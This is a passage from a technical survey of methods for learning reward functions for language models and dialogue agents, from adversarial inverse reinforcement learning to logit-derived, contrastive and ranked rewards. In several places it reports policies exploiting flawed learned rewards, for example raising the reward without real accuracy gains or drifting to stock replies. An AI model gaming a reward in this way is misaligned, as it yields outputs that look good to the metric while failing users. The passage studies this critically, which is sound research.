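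The main experiments compared R-AIRL with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the same expert solutions, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. With the best reward granularity chosen for each combination of model and question set, R-AIRL did better in seven of nine. Using only the sparse reward would also have produced seven wins, one of them by only 0.4 points. The gains on GSM8K were large, from 70.1% to 85.8% for one model and from 76.6% to 90.4% for another. The other four gains were between 1.7 and 2.5 points, with overlapping confidence intervals. A reward that checked the final answer directly did better than R-AIRL in all nine cases.

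Finer-grained rewards were riskier. On GSM8K, one model scored 38.4% with the dense reward, compared with 70.1% from imitation. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's mistakes on single tokens, which add noise to the reward. GDPL had benefited from rewards at every turn, but each of its turns is a complete dialogue act, which is easier to judge than a fragment of a sentence.

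R-AIRL also needed several measures to keep training stable. The discriminator trained alone for 250 steps before the policy began to learn, then received three updates for each policy update. A buffer of the 50 most recent batches kept older examples in the discriminator's training data. After training, Fanconi and colleagues used the finished reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions sampled from the policy it had trained with. This gave higher accuracy than a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, so the reward was informative about that policy's solutions.

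Even so, the learned reward sometimes rose during training without any lasting gain in accuracy on held-out questions, more often when the reward was denser. The discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, which is expected when the policy becomes as good as the expert but also happens when the policy learns to resemble the positive examples without solving more problems. Fanconi and colleagues could tell the two cases apart because they had correct answers to test against.

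## Reading a reward out of a language model's own predictions

A discriminator learns by comparing human dialogue with machine dialogue, but Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, obtained a reward from human text alone. They argued that a language model trained to predict the next word has already learned a reward, which a one-line formula can extract. They then froze the model and used it to score the words of a policy that started as a copy of it.

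### Why next-word training already fits a reward

For the text so far, s, a language model computes a number f(s, a) for every possible next word a. These numbers are its logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp f(s, a) / Σ exp f(s, a′)

The sum runs over every word a′ in the vocabulary. Ordinary next-word training on human text is also called teacher forcing.

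Inverse reinforcement learning can use the same formula with a different quantity, q(s, a), which is the return from choosing a and then acting as well as possible. Hao and colleagues make the usual assumption that people choose better words more often but not always, and they take the probability of each word to be proportional to exp q(s, a). The maximum-likelihood estimate of q is the one that makes the corpus most probable.

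Under this assumption, the probability of a text is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of each choice and each transition. Within a reply, every transition is deterministic, so its probability is 1, and the probability of the starting state doesn't depend on q. Only the choice probabilities depend on q, and the negative logarithm of their product is the next-word loss. Teacher forcing and maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning are therefore the same calculation, and the logits f are the estimate of q.

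To get from q to a reward, Hao and colleagues use the Bellman equation, by which the value of a word is its immediate reward plus the value of the best word available afterwards. If s′ is the text after adding a, then

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − max f(s′, a′)

with the maximum taken over a′. Nothing follows the last word of a reply, so its reward is simply f(s, a). This step also relies on the deterministic transition, which confines the result to a single reply. Beyond that, the formula would need an average over everything the user might say.

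Suppose the frozen model has a logit of 5 for a good word and 1 for a bad one, and the highest logit at the next state is 4 in either case. The reward is 5 − 4 = 1 for the good word and 1 − 4 = −3 for the bad one. Because their logits differ by 4, the frozen model gives the good word about 55 times the probability of the bad one.

These rewards are partly arbitrary, because adding the same number to every logit at a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training doesn't determine that number. If all the logits after the good word were 10 higher, the highest would be 14 and the good word's reward would be −9, less than the bad word's. But the next word's reward would be 10 higher, so the total would stay the same. A shift of c(s) at every state s changes the reward by c(s) − c(s′). When we add up the rewards from some state onward, all the shifts cancel except the one at that state,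 which is the same for every word the policy could choose there, so the best policy doesn't change. The reward for a single word means little by itself, but we can compare the returns of different continuations from the same state.

Hao and colleagues also prove that the largest error in the reward is at most a constant multiple of the largest error in q. However, the largest error in q is measured over all possible texts, including ones no person would write, and training on human text does little to limit errors on those.

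### A perfectly optimized policy copies the frozen model

The formula also implies a limit on what the reward can teach. This is a derivation from the formula, not an experimental result. Write M(s) for the highest logit at state s, and add up the rewards over a reply of T words. Each M(s) after the first appears once with a minus sign, next to the logit of the word that the policy chose at the same state. Rearranging gives

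G = M(s₁) − Σₜ [M(sₜ) − f(sₜ, aₜ)]

M(s₁) depends only on the prompt. Each bracket is the gap between the frozen model's top logit and the logit of the word the policy chose. The gap is never negative and is zero only for a top-ranked word. In the example above, suppose the reply ends after one more word, which is the top choice. The return is then 1 + 4 = 5 for the good word and −3 + 4 = 1 for the bad word.

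The return is therefore highest for the frozen model's greedy output, the reply it produces by taking its most probable word at every step. Fan, Luo and colleagues (2025) published the same cancellation for a block of K words in *KETCHUP*. If every word after the first is the frozen model's top choice, the block's rewards add up to the first word's logit minus the highest logit after the block.

A perfect optimizer would thus train the policy to reproduce text that anyone could get from the frozen model without reinforcement learning. Any improvement over that text has to come from training the policy on new prompts and its own text, and from stopping before the optimum.

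### The dialogue test

Hao and colleagues tested the method on single replies. They trained T5-Base, a small language model, on about 60,000 pairs of context and reply from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. This model supplied both the frozen reward and the starting policy. They then trained the policy on a million lines of film dialogue from OpenSubtitles, without the replies that followed them. They used cleaned versions of both datasets because more than 20% of the original test examples also appeared in the training data.

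| Training after DailyDialog | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.96 | 3.69 |
| Imitation of the real subtitle replies | 8.75 | 3.06 |
| Self-training | 9.10 | 3.73 |
| Reinforcement learning, regression reward | 10.34 | 4.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, logit reward | 11.02 | 4.30 |

In self-training, the model imitates its own replies. The regression reward comes from a network trained to predict a reply's BLEU score. The logit reward did better, even though nobody had fitted it to BLEU. When Hao and colleagues gave each reply's whole reward at the last word, BLEU-2 fell to 9.75, although the total was the same.

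The derivation above implies that a policy that maximized the reward perfectly would score about 8.96, the same as the base model, because all the models replied greedily in the test. The trained policy scored higher because it had not reached that optimum. The improvement depended on how Hao and colleagues trained the policy, particularly how they sampled replies. They drew replies from an older copy of the policy, corrected for the difference in probabilities, and refreshed the copy every 5,000 updates. When they refreshed it at every update, training became unstable, and the policy ended most replies with a promise to think about it. Scores rose quickly and then fell when they refreshed it every 1,000 updates.

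BLEU is also weak evidence about conversation. It measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a generated reply also occur in a reference reply. BLEU-2 uses single words and adjacent pairs, and BLEU-4 includes sequences of up to four words. If the recorded reply is "For how many nights?", the reply "For how many guests?" would get a BLEU-2 score of about 71 out of 100, ignoring punctuation, although it asks for something else. "How long are you staying?" would score 0, because it shares one word with the reference and no pair. A conversation usually allows many good replies, but the corpus records only one. The gain from 8.96 to 11.02 shows that the new replies overlapped more with the recorded ones, but not that people would prefer them or that a longer conversation would go better.

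### A larger frozen model as the scorer

The policy can also learn from a frozen model that isn't a copy of it. In *LLMR*, Li, Hao and Mou (2024) took the same reward from T0-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and used it to train a policy with 220 million. They prompted the larger model for a response without training it on dialogue. This is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher".

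The student trained on the reward scored 7.00 in BLEU-2 on DailyDialog, compared with 5.57 for the teacher and 6.19 for a student that imitated the teacher's replies. On OpenSubtitles the scores were 5.13, 4.67 and 3.87, in the same order. Its replies were also more varied than those of students trained by other distillation methods. Li, Hao and Mou suggest that the imitating student surpassed its teacher on DailyDialog because distillation smoothed out the teacher's noise, and the same may be true of the student trained on the reward. They also measured how much further each student departs from the teacher when continuing its own text than when continuing the teacher's. For the student trained on the reward, this gap stayed low at all reply lengths, which supports the idea that practice on its own text accounts for some of the gain.

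Fan and colleagues used the reward for summaries, translation and school mathematics, not dialogue. To make training less noisy, they counted only the first word's logit and the highest logit after each block of K words, which in effect assumes that the gaps within a block are zero. This gave higher returns than the word-by-word reward, but the task scores improved only slightly. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 25.2% to 25.7% at best, and with K = 16 the summaries got slightly worse. They acknowledge that the return and the task scores don't always rise together. Their teacher was much stronger, with 40.7% in mathematics, and the student stayed below it on all three tasks. So although a student can surpass a poor teacher, this reward contains no information about where a good teacher is wrong.

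### Training the logits to work as values

Ordinary next-word training leaves the overall level of the logits at each state undetermined. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this freedom with a version of inverse soft-Q learning, a method that infers a value function from demonstrations without a discriminator. Their loss, averaged over human text, is

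λ (V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′))² − log π(a | s)

The last term is the usual next-word loss. V(s) = log Σ exp f(s, a) is a soft version of the maximum logit. Since V(s) + log π(a | s) equals f(s, a), the bracket is Hao and colleagues' reward with a soft maximum and a discount factor. The extra term therefore keeps the rewards on human text small. A shift of 10 at a single state would create large rewards of opposite sign on neighboring words, and the loss would penalize both. With λ = 0, only the next-word loss remains.

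Wulfmeier and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on summaries, translation and mathematics. Compared with ordinary training, their method improved task performance slightly and the diversity of outputs by more. The basic version needs only the fixed dataset, so it doesn't have to generate new text during training. An update of the smallest model took 196 milliseconds, against 189 for ordinary training, and generating new text for a batch would have added 443 milliseconds.

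They then checked whether better outputs received higher extracted rewards. For summaries of Reddit posts, the rank correlation between total reward and ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for a model with ordinary training. The correlations were 0.43 and −0.05 for translation, and 0.17 and −0.02 for mathematics.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the logit reward than it looks. Each total includes a term, M(s₁) in the derivation above, that depends only on the prompt and that ordinary training leaves arbitrary. This term does not affect which reply is best for a given prompt, but it adds noise to a correlation taken across many prompts. The high correlations also came from a version that mixed some of the model's own outputs into the training data. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that consistent results required these outputs.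 They tested how well the reward ranks outputs, not whether a new policy could learn from it.

### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations is a special case of inverse soft-Q learning. Under the soft Bellman equation, a word's log-probability is its reward plus V(s′) − V(s), the difference in value between successive states. Adding this difference doesn't change which policy is best, so the frozen model's log-probabilities can serve directly as rewards for single words. The coherence term in Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) was a reward of this kind, divided by the length of the reply.

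Without such a division, the reward favors short replies, because a log-probability, like log D, acts as a penalty on every extra word. Li, Vu and colleagues solved this by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

A word gets a positive reward if the final fine-tuned model gives it a higher probability than the model from halfway through fine-tuning does. Both models stay frozen while a new policy, which starts as a copy of the final model, is trained with REINFORCE.

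They fine-tuned four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations of instruction following, then reused the same prompts for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged the results. The new policies beat their fine-tuned starting points in 55% to 67% of comparisons across three sets of prompts. On MT-Bench, which includes conversations of more than one turn, scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 on a ten-point scale. Rewarding each word worked better than giving the same total reward at the end, which left one model with a win rate below 50% on all three sets. Without the checkpoint, win rates fell to between 40% and 51%, so using the raw log-probability as a reward either didn't help or made the policies worse.

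The training used no new prompts, so some of the improvement must have another source. The telescoping limit applies to the logits of a single model, but this reward compares two models. Summed over a reply, it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability at the end of fine-tuning and its probability halfway through. Maximizing it pushes the policy further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving, and can take it past the final model.

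This makes the reward more useful than the logits of one model, but also less safe. A reply whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million gets a reward of log 1000, or about 6.9, while one that went from 20% to 30% gets only 0.4. The highest return may therefore go to a reply to which both frozen models give a very low probability, and only the limits on training keep the policy away from it. Li, Vu and colleagues limited training with a KL penalty and clipped updates. They also proved that if the learned return rises by m, the true return rises by at least m − 2Hε, where H is the maximum length and ε is the largest error in a single reward. With a limit of 200 tokens and a largest error of 0.1, the learned return must rise by more than 40 before this bound guarantees any improvement in the true return.

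### Scoring reasoning by the real next word

In the methods so far, the frozen model scores the policy's own words. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, used a frozen model to score reasoning by how well it predicts a word that a person actually wrote. The policy reads a passage that stops before some word and describes what could plausibly come next. The frozen scorer reads this description without the passage, and the reward is

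r = P(w* | τ)

where τ is the description and w* is the first token of the real next word. Hiding the passage is essential, because otherwise the scorer could predict the word from the passage and reward a description that contributed nothing.

Suppose the passage describes Mary's work in a hospital and ends with "Mary is a", and the next word is "nurse". The policy could earn the reward by picking one word and arguing for it, even though "doctor" fits as well. Shen and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 0.1 times the total difference between the scorer's predictions from the description and its predictions from the passage. A description that points only to "nurse" now loses some reward, because several words could follow the passage.

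They trained two instruction-following models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B, on about 45,000 such positions in narrative prose, chosen so that predicting the next word required some inference. With the penalty, average accuracy on ten reasoning benchmarks rose from 69.7% to 70.8% for the Qwen model and barely changed for the LLaMA model, from 67.1% to 67.4%. Correct handling of questions with an unclear reference improved much more, from 36% to 79% for Qwen and from 14% to 29% for LLaMA. On these questions, a simplified version of another method, which rewards reasoning for raising the real word's probability while the scorer can see the passage, reached only about 15% with either model.

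Human judges compared descriptions for 150 passages. They chose the description from the policy trained with the penalty as the most comprehensive in 83% of cases, against 48% for the original Qwen model, with ties allowed. But when asked which description best matched the word they expected, they chose that policy's description in only 41% of cases, against 69% for the original model's.

Replacing the 8-billion-parameter scorer with a 1-billion-parameter one changed the average benchmark score by only 0.27 points. Because the target is the actual next word in the corpus, the policy isn't limited to imitating the scorer's greedy output. But the reward exists only where the corpus supplies that word, so there is no next word for a dialogue policy to predict after it says something new to a simulated user.

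### Why likelihood makes a poor judge of meaning

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of computing a reward from a language model. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that turns the model's hidden representation of the whole reply into a score. An implicit one uses

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

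where π_ref is usually the model before training. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same language models on the same pairs of chosen and rejected replies, and measured how often each ranked new pairs correctly.

The difference comes from how a training step affects other replies. In an explicit model, raising the score of a chosen reply also raises the scores of replies with similar hidden representations, which tend to have similar meanings. In an implicit model, the same step raises the probabilities of particular words. Because probabilities add up to 1, this lowers the probabilities of other words that fit the same place, including synonyms. Training the model to treat "The Alder is cheap" as a good reply can therefore lower the reward of "The Alder is inexpensive".

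Razin and colleagues proved an extreme case of this. If the hidden representations stay fixed and every reply is one token long, an implicit model's accuracy on tokens not seen in training remains at 50%, however long it trains. An explicit model can do well on the same tokens if its representations capture their meaning.

The implicit models did even worse in a simple experiment. Both they and the explicit models were trained to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, and both ranked those replies perfectly. When the replies were paraphrased, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, meaning they almost always preferred disagreement.

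Results on realistic data were more mixed. UltraFeedback contains ranked chat replies, and RewardMATH contains correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. The figures are averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated replies | 66.5% | 60.2% |
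| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models are worse when the wording changes and the subject stays the same, but they were clearly better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain why they were better in that case.

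Razin and colleagues also found evidence against a rival explanation, that implicit models do badly because they have to learn to write good replies as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit models identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, although they could not generate a single correct route. The comparison with π_ref did not explain the weakness either, because the weakness remained when they removed that comparison.

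None of these experiments tested the methods described above, because all the models learned from pairs of chosen and rejected replies. *Beyond Imitation* is closest to the tested models, since its reward is the same log-ratio with β = 1. It learns only from demonstrations, but next-word training also raises the probability of particular words at the expense of their alternatives, so the same weakness is likely. By the gap formula, the logit rewards in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, *LLMR* and *KETCHUP* depend on wording too. If the frozen model ranks "cheap" first, a policy that writes "inexpensive" loses reward according to the difference in probability, even though the traveller learns the same thing. Wulfmeier and colleagues' extra term links the logits of successive states, but it doesn't give synonyms the same reward.

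The mechanism doesn't apply to *BOW* in the same way, because its scorer receives no further training and reads the policy's description as input. Two descriptions with the same meaning can therefore lead to similar predictions. Exact words matter only for the target word, where a description that points to "physician" may receive little reward if the author wrote "doctor". This criticism does not apply to the discriminators of the previous section because they are explicit reward models.

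## Learning a reward by comparing real, altered and ranked texts

A corpus of ordinary conversations contains no quality ratings, but a program can make comparisons from it by pairing a real reply with a wrong one, or by producing several versions of a dialogue and ranking them with an automatic score. A separate network then learns to score texts in agreement with these comparisons. Unlike a discriminator trained against a generator, this network can learn from examples prepared in advance, so it is easy to freeze. What it learns depends on which examples are chosen.

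### Real replies against random ones

Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, used Persona-Chat, a collection of small talk between people with about 18,000 training dialogues. A reply gets +1 if a person gave it at that point in the dialogue, and −1 if it is a human reply drawn at random from elsewhere. The dialogue's reward is the sum, so a dialogue with eight scored replies gets between −8 and 8. In one example, a speaker has just watched a horror movie. The partner's real answer, about preferring to read, gets +1, while a random "i am good how about you" gets −1.

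To turn this rule into a learned reward, they replaced varying numbers of replies and trained a recurrent network to predict each dialogue's total from its sentences. In a companion paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots Using Clustered Actions and Human-Likeness Rewards* (2019), Cuayáhuitl, Choi and colleagues found that predicted and true totals correlated strongly only when the network read at least 10 sentences of history, and that it did best with 25.

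The chatbots trained directly on the +1 and −1 rewards, because the corpus shows which of 20 candidate replies was real. After training, the learned predictor chose which of 100 chatbots, each trained on a different cluster of dialogues, should speak. On unseen dialogues, this ensemble picked the real reply 32% of the time, compared with 8% for a single chatbot trained on all the clusters and about 5% for random choice. All the chatbots did far better on their training dialogues.

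Fifteen judges rated 500 dialogues for fluency, engagingness and consistency, and their average ratings correlated with the dialogue rewards at 0.90 to 0.91. The dialogues were 100 conversations in five versions, each with a different source of replies. One source was the real person and another was random selection. A score that only separates sensible replies from nonsense would correlate well on such a set, so the result is weak evidence that the reward can rank two reasonable replies.

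Suppose the traveller asks which of two hotels is cheaper, and the correct answer is "The Alder is cheaper than the Cedar." The reply "The Cedar is cheaper than the Alder" is on topic but false. Random replacement almost never produces this kind of mistake, so the network gets almost no training examples of it. Even with such examples, the 2019 network could not have learned to reject the false reply, because it represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors. The two sentences contain the same words, so they have the same average and get the same reward.

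### Choosing the wrong replies

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, derive what a model learns from such pairs. If nothing restricts the form of the score, the best score for a reply y in context x is

s(x, y) = (1/β) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + C

where p is how often y is the real reply, q is how often the program offers it as the wrong one, β sets the scale and C is a constant. A discriminator learns the same ratio, with the policy's replies in place of the program's.

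When the program draws wrong replies at random from other contexts, q is how common a reply is overall, so the reward measures how strongly the reply is associated with the topic. Suppose people say "It's cheap" 50 times as often after a question about hotel prices as they do overall, and the same is true of "It's expensive". With β = 1 and C = 0, both replies score log 50, or about 3.9.

*WeaSuL^π* (Khandelwal, 2021) used a wider range of alterations, but its reward estimator kept changing along with the policy. It replaced half of a conversation or a single reply in some examples, and shuffled turns or pairs of words in others. A fluent policy seldom makes mistakes like the shuffled ones, so those examples are a poor guide to its actual errors. Another comparison required the chatbot's last two replies to resemble each other more than the earlier one resembled a random sentence. This favors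 similarity between consecutive turns, which the hand-written reward of 2016 had penalized as repetition.

A text with only one fact changed is harder to tell from the original. Li, Fan and colleagues tested such changes on image captions, so their results are not evidence about dialogue. They used a program to change one detail of a web caption, such as the color of a fence, and trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model to prefer the original. They used labeled preferences only to decide which layer of the frozen model to read. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the reward ranked 72.4% of pairs correctly on VL-RewardBench, a test of multimodal reward models, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. When the wrong captions all came from other images, the scoring layer reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs but did worse on a benchmark than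 the untrained model.

They also trained a reward to compare human captions with captions written by the policy, as a dialogue discriminator does. That reward was right on only 36% of benchmark pairs, well below chance. When choosing among several captions, it picked ones with more invented objects. Machine captions differed from human ones in length and style as well as accuracy, and according to the formula, the reward reflects all of these differences.

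The caption results would carry over to dialogue only if the reward model's input includes the database entry. A vision-language model can check the color of the fence against the image, but without the database entry, a dialogue reward model cannot learn to prefer "cheap" to "expensive" because it is true of the Alder. It can learn only which word is more common. The originals do not all have to be correct. In a simplified model, Li, Fan and colleagues show that if a share η of the originals is correct, the correct version still scores higher by a margin of log(η/(1 − η)). The margin is 2.2 when 90% are correct and zero at 50%.

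Several of the same researchers trained a reward model on unlabeled web text in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The model learns to prefer a text's true continuation to continuations of other texts in the same batch. This applies the 2019 random-reply comparison to web text, and the formula implies that it also rewards a close fit with the preceding text.

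A good benchmark score does not guarantee a useful reward. Two scoring layers trained on different subsets of the altered captions scored almost the same on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but differed more at judging hallucination (72.0% and 78.4%). None of the rewards trained on altered captions helped a policy choose better captions from 16 of its own. A reward trained on the policy's own captions, sorted by an automatic check for mentions of objects not in the image, cut the share of captions with such errors by 5.1 percentage points, even though its VL-RewardBench score was lower, at 61.5%. The same check supplied the training labels and measured the improvement, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

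### Ranking dialogues by an automatic score

A ranking needs several versions of a dialogue that differ in quality. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021), in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*, collected these from a policy still learning to imitate the MultiWOZ dialogues. They scored each version with an automatic metric for whole dialogues and trained a reward on pairs of versions.

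Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, extended this method to rankings of three or more dialogues. They ordered the dialogues by the Combined Score,

0.5 × (Inform + Success) + BLEU

Inform is the percentage of dialogues in which the system offers a suitable hotel, restaurant or other item, and Success is the percentage in which it answers every request for information. For a single dialogue, each is either 0 or 100. Both can be computed without human ratings, but they require the user's goal, which MultiWOZ records.

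The reward model takes the tracked state of the dialogue, the system's reply and the user's goal, and gives each turn a reward R between 0 and 1. The total, J, is the sum of these rewards over a dialogue. Feng and colleagues compared only dialogues with the same number of turns because they considered the tasks in them to be similarly difficult. This also prevents a dialogue from ranking higher just because it is longer.

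They proposed two losses. RewardNet uses the size of the scores S:

L = −Σᵢ [Sᵢ / Σₖ Sₖ] log [Φ(Jᵢ) / Σₖ Φ(Jₖ)]

Here Φ is an increasing positive function, such as Φ(J) = J. If three dialogues have Combined Scores of 120, 60 and 20, their shares of the total are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With Φ(J) = J, the loss is then lowest when their total rewards are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1.

RewardMLE uses only the order. With the best dialogue numbered 1,

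L = −Σᵢ log [Φ(Jᵢ) / Σₖ≥ᵢ Φ(Jₖ)]

Each fraction is the probability of picking the next-best dialogue from those that remain. With Φ(J) = exp(J), totals of 3, 2 and 1 in the right order give a loss of 0.72, and the same totals in reverse give 3.72. Small errors in the metric matter less here if they don't change the order.

Both losses constrain only the total rewards, so they don't determine how much each turn contributes. A turn that appears often in good dialogues and rarely in bad ones tends to get a higher reward, but this depends on what the ranked dialogues contain.

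Feng and colleagues then fixed the reward model and trained the agent on recorded conversations, without a user simulator. For the dialogue history h, the recorded reply a and the agent's own reply ã, the response loss was

L = −E[R(a) log π(a | h)] − α E_π[R(ã)]

The first term trains the agent to imitate human replies, weighting each by its reward, so a reply with a reward of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with 0.3. The second trains the agent to produce replies with higher rewards, using the Gumbel-Softmax to pass gradients from the reward model to the agent. The discount factor was zero, so training ignored later rewards. The agent could learn to account for a reply's later effects only through the reward model, if that model had learned which replies belong to successful dialogues.

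| Training on MultiWOZ 2.0 | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (MinTL, 2020) | 84.88 | 74.91 | 17.89 | 97.78 |
| Reward from pairs (2021 method) | 91.37 | 82.80 | 17.70 | 104.78 |
| RewardNet, three dialogues, weighted imitation only | 92.77 | 84.28 | 17.74 | 106.27 |
| RewardNet, three dialogues, both terms | 92.63 | 84.32 | 18.35 | 106.83 |

Most of the improvement over MinTL came from weighting the imitation, and moving from pairs to triples added about 1.5 points. RewardNet scored 99.75 with a fifth of the training data, more than MinTL scored with all of it.

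Feng and colleagues used the Combined Score both to rank the training dialogues and to grade the finished agents. The results therefore show that a learned reward can train a policy to score well on the metric used to rank the dialogues, but not that the reward captured any quality the metric misses. The team also asked 10 people to rate replies to 50 turns, and their agent scored higher than two earlier ones on appropriateness and fluency. These ratings covered single replies, so they can't show whether whole conversations went better.

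### Recognizing which policy wrote a text

Other researchers have tried to pre-train reward models on large amounts of unlabeled text, as developers do with language models. *GRAM* (2025) first trains its reward model to generate two replies to each prompt, then trains it on human preferences. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced POLAR, which pre-trains a model to compare two texts and recognize whether they came from the same policy.

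A program takes the opening of an ordinary text, up to 1,024 tokens long. One randomly chosen language model, A, continues it twice, and another, B, continues it once. The reward model reads the opening p and two of the continuations, and minimizes

L = −log σ(r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁))

The logistic function σ turns the difference in reward into a probability. If the rewards are equal, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If A's second text scores 3 points higher than B's, σ is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. Both comparisons use the first continuation, A₁, as the reference.

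Language models wrote all the texts that the reward model compares, though people wrote most of the openings. The texts came to 3.6 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version, POLAR-7B. Nearly all came from 131 base models, including 78 checkpoints from a single training run. The rest came from 53 chat models. POLAR therefore learns how language models differ from one another, and nothing at this stage marks one of them as better. Pre-training took about a week on 912 GPUs, not including the generation of the texts.

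Human judgment enters in a short second stage. Annotators ranked three replies to each of 150,000 prompts, and the best reply became the reference:

L = −log σ(r(p, best, second) − r(p, best, third))

Dou and colleagues present 150,000 examples as very few compared with the roughly 40 million they list for Skywork, a rival reward model. But elsewhere in the same appendix they say Skywork was trained on 80,000 preference pairs, so the saving in labels is doubtful.

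POLAR also needs a reference whenever it scores a reply. In one example, the prompt asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the one-sentence reference correctly answers 3. An exact copy of the reference scores 0.69. A correct answer in slightly different words scores −1.34, but a copy with the 3 changed to a 2 scores −9.52, so the reward depends on more than shared wording. However, a correct answer that spells out the word and counts the letters scores only −6.48, although many users would find it just as good.

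In tests of agreement with human rankings, POLAR received the best of three replies as a reference and chose the better of the other two. POLAR-7B was right 81.0% of the time on STEM questions and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 54.8% and 57.9% for the best earlier reward models. Much of this lead comes from the reference. A standard similarity measure between the candidate and the reference, with no training on rankings, reached 72.9% and 78.1%. Giving the reference to two earlier reward models helped less. The better of them reached 60.7% on STEM, and both reached 60.5% on creative writing.

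The lead is also much smaller elsewhere. On chat, the 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR scored 75.1%, against 72.3% for a Skywork model without a reference. Across all categories, the averages were 74.0% and 72.4%. Before it was trained on the human rankings, the same POLAR model averaged 66.3%, about the same as the similarity measure.

The reinforcement learning experiments give better evidence for pre-training. Dou and colleagues trained four language models on 1.25 million prompts, with references from stronger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.36 to 56.33 with POLAR-7B, but only to 49.64 with the best earlier reward model. Three automated tests of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, account for 5.3 points of the 9.0-point gain with POLAR-7B. The model's score on MT-Bench, which is partly multi-turn, rose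 only from 8.15 to 8.46 out of ten.

The references alone don't explain the gains. When Dou and colleagues trained three of the models to imitate the same references, two became slightly worse and the third gained 1.3 points, while POLAR-7B improved all three by about 6 to 7 points. In a further experiment with InternLM3-8B, an ordinary reward model trained on the same human rankings raised the average score from 56.49 to 59.73. Adding references raised it to 60.76, and adding pre-training as well raised it to 63.18, so pre-training accounted for a little over a third of the total gain.

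For a dialogue policy, the main obstacle is obtaining a reference. As with *BOW*, the corpus has no target once the policy says something new, so another model has to write the reference, and the reward then depends on that model's quality. Dou and colleagues report early signs that a reference from a different prompt with similar reasoning can also work, which would make references easier to obtain.

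### What counts as good

Suppose the system finds the traveller a cheap hotel and adds, correctly and without being asked, that building work next door starts at 7 a.m. No clerk in the corpus gave such a warning, though most travellers would appreciate it.

A reward trained on random replacements would probably give the reply a high score because the reply fits the conversation, but it would score a false warning just as highly. A reward trained on altered facts could score the true warning above the false one if its input mentioned the building work. However, its training would not lead it to score the true warning above a reply that left the matter out, since neither contains an altered fact. In the Combined Score, the warning adds nothing to Inform or Success because it answers no request, and its extra words may lower BLEU. POLAR would probably give the reply a lower score for departing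 from the reference, unless the reference also contained the warning.

A "good" text is thus one that fits its context, lacks a known kind of damage, scores well on a metric, or resembles a chosen reply. Any of these can correlate with usefulness to the traveller, but none of them measures it. Of the dialogue and text rewards described here, only POLAR and *GRAM* learn from people's opinions of replies, and both get those opinions from labeled preferences, not from the conversations.

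## Learning a reward from people's reactions in chat logs

Chatbot users often judge replies without being asked. After a booking, one traveller writes "haha perfect, thank you!", another taps a heart under the message, and a third leaves. Researchers call these signals implicit feedback. They are easy to collect and come from the system's actual users. But people laugh, say thank you and tap hearts for many reasons, and they usually don't react at all, so turning reactions into a reward takes a lot of guesswork.

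### Reward functions over a fixed log

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 small chatbots on a website and recorded 14,232 pairs of user message and reply. They then wrote several reward functions and computed them over the finished log:

- For sentiment, a ready-made network that predicts emojis scored the user's answer. An extra reward went to conversations whose happiest moment came after their unhappiest.
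- For laughter, a program counted how often "ha" occurred in the user's answer.
- For engagement, it counted the words in the user's answer and the turns in the conversation.
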